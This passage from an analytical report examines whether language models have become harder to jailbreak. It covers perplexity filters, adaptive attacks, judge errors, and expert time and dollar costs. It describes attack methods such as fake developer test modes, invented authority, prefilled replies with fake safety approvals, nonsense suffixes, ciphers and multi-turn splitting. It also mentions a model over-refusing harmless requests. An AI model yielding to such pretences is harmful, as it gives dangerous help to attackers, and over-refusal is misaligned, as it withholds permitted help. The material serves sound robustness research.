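The 3,000 checks cover 100 prompts, six models and five filter settings. The jailbreak succeeded in 346 of them, and the perplexity filter flagged none. Deleting text from the end didn't help either, because the persuasive content of a role-play prompt runs through the whole text, with no separate suffix to remove.

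Only the large contrasts in this table are reliable. The two columns come from different models and scoring methods, and Pratap and colleagues did not attack their models with nonsense suffixes. Small differences within the audit may be noise. For example, success against one model, Gemma 4, rose from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter in place, even though a filter that can only block prompts can't make attacks more successful. The difference between 13.33% and 15.17% is smaller than that rise. But the perplexity filter predictably missed fluent prompts, since its inventors had warned that it would not catch jailbreaks written by people.

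A filter that catches only odd text can raise the share of successful attacks that are fluent. Suppose 1,000 prompts succeed against a model, half of them odd and half fluent. If the developer adds a filter that stops 95% of the odd prompts and none of the fluent ones, 25 odd prompts and 500 fluent ones still succeed.

| | Odd prompts that succeed | Fluent prompts that succeed | Total | Fluent share |
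|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| With the filter | 25 | 500 | 525 | 95% |

The fluent share rises from 50% to 95%, yet the model would still comply with all 1,000 prompts if they reached it.

The whole system has improved, however, because 475 of the 1,000 attacks no longer work. If a company offers the model only through its own website, the filter makes the system more robust against one class of attack, though it may also flag harmless prompts. If the weights are public, attackers can run the model without the filter. In either case, fluent attacks work as well as before.

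A better filter may not change the mix of successful attacks. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) tested a filter that reads the model's answer instead of the prompt. The filter blocked between 52% and 56% of the answers obtained by each of three attack methods, whether the attack text looked odd or ordinary. If such a filter stopped 54% of both groups in the example, 230 odd and 230 fluent prompts would still succeed. The system would block 540 attacks instead of 475, but fluent prompts would still make up 50% of the successful ones.

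Attackers can also adapt to a filter, and *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* comes closest to a controlled test of this. The paper's filter scores a text by how common its pairs of neighbouring tokens are. Set to pass 99.9% of ordinary text, the filter reduced the success rates of two attacks that produce strange strings to about zero. But when the researchers restricted the stronger attack, a random search, to strings that the filter would pass, its average success rate across ten models fell only from 89% to 82%. An attack in which a language model writes fluent prompts succeeded 13% of the time with or without the filter.

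The adapted strings contained more common pairs of tokens, so by this measure the attacks had become more natural while the models stayed the same. A reader might still find the strings meaningless, because a text made of common pairs can make no sense. A stricter filter stopped more attacks, and the random search then rarely succeeded on more than 25% of requests to Llama 2-7B, but this filter would also reject 5% of ordinary texts.

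In 2023, filters seemed harder to get around. Jain and colleagues added a perplexity penalty to the suffix search but had difficulty producing strings that both passed the filter and worked as attacks. At the strongest penalty that still allowed the attack to work, only 20% of the strings passed a filter that checked the text in short stretches. The later result suggests that this was largely a limitation of the search.

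The N-gram study also compares models under the same search. Without a filter, the token pairs in the random search's attacks were more common against Llama 3.1-8B than against the older Llama 2-7B. The researchers suggest that developers may have trained the newer model on gibberish attacks, which would mean that the change in the attacks came from the model. But the newer model was also easier to break. The search succeeded on 97% of requests to it, compared with 82% for the older one. With the filter and adapted attacks, the rates were 96% and 63%.

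A comparison of two models can't establish a general rule. The study also divided all text into tokens the way Llama 2 does, which may have made strings found for Llama 3.1 look more or less common than they would otherwise. Still, the comparison avoids the problem of a changing attacker, and its result is the opposite of what we would expect if natural attacks indicated robustness.

### Attacks that nobody tries or reports

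Researchers decide which attacks to test before they see whether a model resists them. According to *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, people often discard high-perplexity attacks as impractical. If they do so before testing, these attacks will become rarer in the literature even if models remain just as vulnerable to them. Pratap and colleagues wanted to study fluent prompts, so the collection they used contains only those and can't show how common they are among all successful jailbreaks.

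On closed models, account suspensions can also affect which attacks researchers finish testing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) left such models out of its experiments, partly because sending harmful requests often got accounts suspended, and interrupted tests could bias the results. If a company's monitoring detects strange strings sooner than ordinary sentences, researchers will complete fewer tests of attacks that use such strings on its models.

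The choice of attack can change which model looks most robust, even when every attack is fluent. In the 2026 audit, four of the six models refused all 100 jailbreaks with no defence in place. Pratap and colleagues then spread harmful requests over four messages while a monitor checked the conversation. These attacks succeeded against those four models 5.0% to 75.7% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was highest for DeepSeek-R1, which would have looked like one of the safest models in a test that used only single messages.

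### How scoring changes the comparison

Changing the scoring method can make fluent attacks look more or less successful, even when the models and attacks stay the same. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests for each model. One of the methods, mentioned earlier, translates the request into a language with little training data. Its success rate was 96.0% under keyword matching, which counts a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. The rate was 2.7% under a stricter judge, the language model Qwen3-30B, which also checked whether the reply was specific and convincing.

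Many of the missing successes were not harmful replies. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such a reply as a success because it contains no refusal.

Their results also allow a direct comparison between a fluent attack and an odd one. In the fluent attack, PAIR, a language model rewords the request after each failure. The odd attack adds a nonsense suffix to the request. The last column gives PAIR's share of the two attacks' combined successes.

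| Scoring method | Fluent rewording | Nonsense suffix | Fluent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 137 of 150 (91%) | 99 of 150 (66%) | 58% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 69 of 150 (46%) | 32 of 150 (21%) | 68% |
| Qwen3-30B with detailed criteria | 31 of 150 (21%) | 40 of 150 (27%) | 44% |

If one year's study used the strict judge and the next year's used the classifier, the fluent share would appear to rise from 44% to 68% with no change in the models or the attacks. Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiment only once, so the small lead for nonsense suffixes under the strict judge could be due to chance. The fluent attack also submitted three final versions of each request instead of one, and used Qwen3-30B to guide its search. It is therefore hard to tell which attack is better, which is a good reason not to rely on the fluent share.

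Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for this distortion. Let α be the true success rate. The judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes and mistakes a share FPR of the failures for successes. On average, the measured rate is then

$$\text{measured rate}=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, two systems each give harmful help half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. On the first system, the judge recognises 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, the figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The first system looks much safer, even though both are equally vulnerable and the judge is equally accurate on both.

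Judges' errors can also differ between types of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that nonsense suffixes may confuse a model into giving irrelevant replies that judges mistake for harmful help. If so, a lenient judge would exaggerate the success of these attacks, and replacing it with a better one would make attacks seem to become more natural. In the results above, however, switching from keyword matching to the strict judge lowered the fluent attack's measured success more. Researchers have no standard correction for old figures, so they have to check the judge against human labels for each kind of attack.

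Such checks can give very different results for the same judge. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, a widely used judge from the HarmBench benchmark agreed with human labels on 92% of 2,000 replies. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which compared four judges with 6,642 human labels, the same judge correctly judged only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% of Gemma's. On average, the four judges did little better than chance.

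The difference probably comes largely from which replies people labelled. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, they labelled only replies that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. A judge can therefore be accurate on replies in general and still be poor at telling successful attacks from false positives. In one test, an attack that retries with random character changes up to 10,000 times appeared to be the best of those compared, but it came last after the researchers corrected for false positives.

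Repeated attempts also raise the success rate when every reply is scored correctly. If each independent attempt has probability p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which nonsense suffixes succeeded on 31% of requests and a rival method on 89%. The rival method left the requests in plain language and varied the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. It collected 392 replies to each request, while the suffix method collected only one. The rival method may have scored higher only because it had more attempts.

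Nguyen and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2. None succeeded by the strict judge's standard when sent once, but half got at least one reply that the judge counted as harmful when each was sent 100 times without changing a word. An unaltered request is as natural as an attack can look, but these requests succeeded because they were repeated.

### How much a shift should change one's mind

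Suppose that attacks on a new model look more natural than attacks on its predecessor. Let R be the hypothesis that the new model is more robust, and N the observation that the attacks have become more natural. Bayes' rule in odds form is

$$\frac{P(R\mid N)}{P(\text{not }R\mid N)}=\frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not }R)}\times\frac{P(N\mid R)}{P(N\mid \text{not }R)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the shift if the new model is more robust, divided by the probability of the shift if it isn't.

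In a hypothetical example, an observer gives R a probability of 20% before seeing the attacks, so the odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. If the shift is three times as likely when the model is more robust than when it is not, the odds rise to 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75/1.75, or about 43%. The probability more than doubles, but the observer should still think the model is probably no more robust.

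Now suppose that testers attacked the old model with a suffix search and the new one with a language model that can return only fluent text. The attacks will look more natural whether or not the new model is more robust. Both probabilities in the likelihood ratio are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 0.25, a probability of 20%. A new filter that removes nearly all odd strings would also keep the ratio close to 1. If natural attacks usually went with weaker models, as they did for the two Llama models, the ratio would be below 1, and a ratio of 0.5 would lower the probability to about 11%.

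For the ratio to differ from 1, testers need methods that can find both odd and fluent attacks, and they need to hold the following fixed for both models:

- the search methods, including their starting points and any penalty for unreadable text
- access to the model, computing budget and number of attempts per request
- the forbidden requests and any filters around the model
- the standard for success, with a judge whose errors are equally common for both models and both kinds of attack
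- the rule for deciding which attacks to report

The procedure has to stay the same, but the prompts don't, since testers should run each search afresh on each model.

These precautions remove other causes of a shift, but they don't guarantee a ratio above 1. The ratio depends on how often natural attacks accompany greater robustness in language models, and two Llama models are too few to estimate this. A test this careful would also measure the success rate of each kind of attack on each model, which is more direct evidence of robustness than the mix of attacks.

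## Do recent language models cost more to break?

Some recent models take more effort to break. Experts now need hours rather than minutes to get help with biological misuse from the best-defended systems. Attackers can still break other recent models within minutes, or for less than $300. These figures measure an attacker's effort directly, so they can show whether models have become more robust, whatever the successful attacks look like.

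### Expert time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since 2023. Its experts look for a universal jailbreak and record how long the search takes. A jailbreak counts only if it produces answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This rules out attacks that get a reply but badly impair the model.

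In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared attacks on two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in about 10 minutes, but the second took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long. The two attacks worked about equally well.

However, the two times measure different kinds of work. The expert broke the first system by finding and applying a jailbreak that was already public, but had to develop a new one for the second. The 10 minutes therefore leave out the time somebody else spent inventing the public jailbreak, much as the Go adversaries benefited from earlier training. If inventing it took three hours, breaking the first system from scratch would have taken a little over three hours, and the increase would be only about twofold. But 10 minutes is the right figure for someone who only wants to misuse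 the first system, because they could copy the public jailbreak.

The comparison may also mix progress over time with differences between companies. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes an improvement between model generations, but AISI doesn't name the two systems or their developers.

AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, including the second one here.

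### Differences between subjects, companies and types of access

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Xander Davies (2025) called attack time a "pretty rough metric" and gave further examples of how much it varies.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, different subjects | Other harmful requests: 10 minutes | Biological misuse: 5 hours | 30 |
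| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| Two systems released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |

Changing the subject of the request can matter almost as much as six months of progress. Two testers attacking the same model could disagree completely about how safe it is if one asked about biology and the other about something else.

Davies also estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. An attacker who has the weights can run the model without a filter and cheaply remove its trained refusals.

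In a public competition where people attacked many models, more capable models resisted slightly better, but nowhere near 40 times better. AISI compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and found an R² of 0.097 (a correlation of about 0.31), so capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the large gains to companies' investment in safeguards. The evidence on capability comes from one competition and one capability test, which Davies acknowledges is flawed.

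AISI adds that greater capability can even help an attacker. For example, a model may understand the ciphers described earlier when a weaker monitoring program does not.

### A price in dollars

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in California, measures cost in money. For its leaderboard, described earlier, Timm and colleagues sent the same 1,500 attacks to four leading models in July 2026. An attack had to pass three rounds in at least one dangerous field:

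1. It had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests.
2. It then had to work on at least half of 24 new requests.
3. Finally, it had to work on at least 75% of all 72 requests in the field.

Three automated raters scored each reply for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and a reply had to satisfy all three to count as a success. When people checked 600 replies, the raters had wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. The counts below are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

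| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The figures of $58 and $278 are simple averages, the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. That division is impossible for the other two models, so Timm and colleagues used a formula for the expected cost of a search. In slightly simplified form, it is

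$$\text{cost}=c\,\big[8+95s\big]\cdot\frac{1}{w}\cdot r$$

The price of one attempt is c. The attacker tries each candidate attack on 8 requests, and a share s of the candidates do well enough to be tried on 95 more. A candidate passes both tests with average probability w, so the attacker expects to go through 1/w candidates. The last factor, r, is 1 if the working attacks are all different and higher if many are near copies, because a random search is less likely to find a few clusters of attacks than many scattered ones.

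With invented values of 2 cents per attempt, s = 10%, w = 2% and r = 1.5, the attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate and goes through 50 candidates, which costs $17.50. Multiplying by 1.5 gives about $26.

If 1,000 random attacks all fail, w might still be slightly above zero. If w were 0.3%, there would be about a 5% chance that all 1,000 would fail. This gives 95% confidence that w is no higher than 0.3%, so an attacker should expect to try at least 333 attacks to find one that works. The $14,200 bound comes from this kind of reasoning. It applies only to attacks built at random from the same set of techniques, and an attacker might never find a universal jailbreak among them, however much they spend.

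FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the spread between models as more than a hundredfold. That figure compares a simple average for the weak models with a statistical bound for the strong ones. When Timm and colleagues apply the formula to Grok 4.5, the cost is $102 to $206, depending on the field. If the attacker skips the first test and tries every candidate on all 103 requests, the cost rises to between $719 and $954. The bound for the strong models is $14,200 in both cases. The gap between Grok 4.5 and the strong models therefore ranges from about 15-fold to about 245-fold, depending on the method. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

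The divide did not appear in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. This fits AISI's finding that companies defend this subject best.

### Models that held, and then broke

The leaderboard left out attacks that adapt to the target, and experts who can adapt their attacks have broken some of the models that resisted the ones it included. FAR.AI's tests also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. However, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version.

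According to OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6, cited by the security company Penligent, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar methods. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* also reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

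At a hypothetical rate of $500 an hour, six hours of expert work would cost $3,000, far less than $14,200. Breaking the model could therefore cost less than the lower bound for random search.

We also can't conclude from these six hours that models have stopped improving since AISI's 7-hour result, because the earlier test concerned biology and the later one cyberattacks, and companies use different defenses for each.

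### An old jailbreak on a new model

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which FAR.AI tested in May 2026, is an example of a new model that took no more effort to break. It refused every harmful request that testers made directly. Struppek and colleagues then tried three jailbreaks and recorded how long an attacker would need for each.

| Attack | How it works | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak | Pretends that the model is in an unrestricted test mode for developers | 15 minutes | 100% |
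| False authority | Invents a user with special authorisation | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefilled reply | Starts the model's answer with a fake safety check that approves the request | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The first is the jailbreak mentioned earlier, which someone had shared on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Neither the attack nor the resistance to it had changed from one model to the next. The other two required more time and access but worked no better. Both needed control of the system message, and the third also required writing part of the model's reply.

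All three attacks rely on pretences that a person can easily understand, and this model had almost no resistance to them. But Struppek and colleagues did not report trying ciphers or nonsense suffixes, so the result doesn't show that natural attacks work better than bizarre ones.

### A better model or better protection around it?

The developer of a closed system usually trains the model to refuse, adds classifiers, and watches accounts for signs of misuse. An attacker has to get past all of these defences, so a change in any one of them may explain why a system has become harder to break. AISI attributes the recent progress to new training methods, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

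OpenAI has published enough about its 2026 models to separate some of these layers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the improvements in GPT-5.6 to changes in the system around the model, including classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of a harmful answer. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI put more work into training the model itself.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the models with classifiers and other production safeguards switched off. The table shows the share of jailbreak attempts that each model resisted. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models released later in September.

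| Subject | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyberattacks | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

Without its classifiers, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted these attacks in biology and cybersecurity about as well as GPT-5.5 did, with small differences that are within the margin of error. This fits OpenAI's account that the progress in GPT-5.6 came mainly from changes outside the model.

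The seemingly enormous jump to GPT-6 Astra comes from a test that favours newer models. OpenAI instructed other AI models to write attacks that would break earlier GPT models, which partly explains those models' low scores. Half of the prompts came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra is less likely to have merely learned to recognise one attacker's style. But those prompts were not adapted to Astra either.

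A second test is more informative because the attackers could read Astra's answers and change their approach over several messages. OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt within a given budget. The attackers differed from those used in Astra's training, and Astra again did better than earlier models. OpenAI cautions that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores may come from refusing too many requests, including harmless ones.

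Four private red-teaming firms tested GPT-6 Astra with all safeguards switched on and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, which require that the model still perform well. The testers had more information than an ordinary attacker because they could see which stage of the defences had blocked each attempt. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added fixes for them.

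Account controls raise the cost of an attack in a way that prompt tests rarely measure. OpenAI can move a suspicious account to a stricter version of the model or suspend it, so someone who needs hundreds of failed attempts to find a jailbreak may lose several accounts. FAR.AI's formula counts only the price of input and output text, not the lost accounts.

### Why the same model can have several prices

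Few people produced these measurements. AISI's 40-fold result compares one search on each of two systems, so a lucky idea or a few unproductive hours could change it noticeably. At FAR.AI, a single experienced red-teamer chose all 500 expert attacks. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of that person's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46.2% and 1.8%. The $58 and $278 therefore apply to a patient attacker with good software but no particular skill at jailbreaking.

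The time needed to break a model depends on access as well as skill. In its work with OpenAI, AISI could see the reasoning of the programs that monitored the model, and OpenAI switched off some protections and enforcement so that AISI could test the parts separately. An outsider without this access would probably need longer. AISI also expects that a novice would have needed far more than the 7 hours its expert took.

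Part of the cost of breaking a model has nothing to do with safety, because FAR.AI's cost per attempt depends on what the developer charges for using the model. If a company halved its prices and changed nothing else, breaking its model would cost half as much by this measure.

Using a published jailbreak also takes less effort than discovering one, because anyone can find and copy it in a few minutes. The developer of a closed model can then block that jailbreak, which makes attackers work harder again, but nobody can recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

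Automated attackers are reducing the effort needed to find jailbreaks. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports about 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its search, counting only the computing used by the model under attack. The two figures cover different work, and OpenAI's newer attackers use computing power more efficiently, so the lower figure does not mean that Astra was easier to break.

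Suppose a new model takes twice as many attempts to break as the old one, but each automated attempt now costs a tenth as much. Breaking the new model then costs a fifth of what breaking the old one used to cost, even though the new model is more robust. To measure the improvement, testers have to attack both models with the same tools at the same time. FAR.AI compared models from different companies this way, and its tests of Grok 4.3 and 4.5, only two weeks apart, come close to doing the same for successive generations. In those tests, random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3.

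### Do costly attacks look more natural?

Testing the claim about natural attacks directly would require knowing both what kind of attack broke each model and how much that attack cost. These sources provide only partial data on the two together.

| Source | What it records about the attack | What it records about the cost |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Whether the jailbreak was already public or new | Expert time for each system |
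| FAR.AI leaderboard | Which techniques each attack combined, but not published by name | Dollars for each model and field, not for each kind of attack |
| FAR.AI's DeepSeek test | How each of three attacks works | Attacker's time for each, on one model |
| OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra | Subject of the request and type of test | Resistance by number of attempts, not by kind of attack |

FAR.AI is closest to having the necessary data. Timm and colleagues know which techniques went into every attack and measured how much each technique raised the success rate. They leave these details out of the public version to prevent misuse, but share them with governments, developers and established security researchers, some of whom could check whether readable attacks became more expensive than encoded ones.

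Davies expects attacks to become more complex as defences improve, at least where determined attackers keep trying. But a more complex attack isn't necessarily more natural. It might be a longer and more convincing story, or a request wrapped in several layers of code. AISI says only that the jailbreak that took 7 hours was new. The comparison would support the popular account of jailbreaks if the public jailbreak that broke the earlier system was a nonsense string and the new one was a persuasive story, but contradict it if the public one was a simple role-play and the new one was a cipher. The time required would have risen 40-fold in either case.
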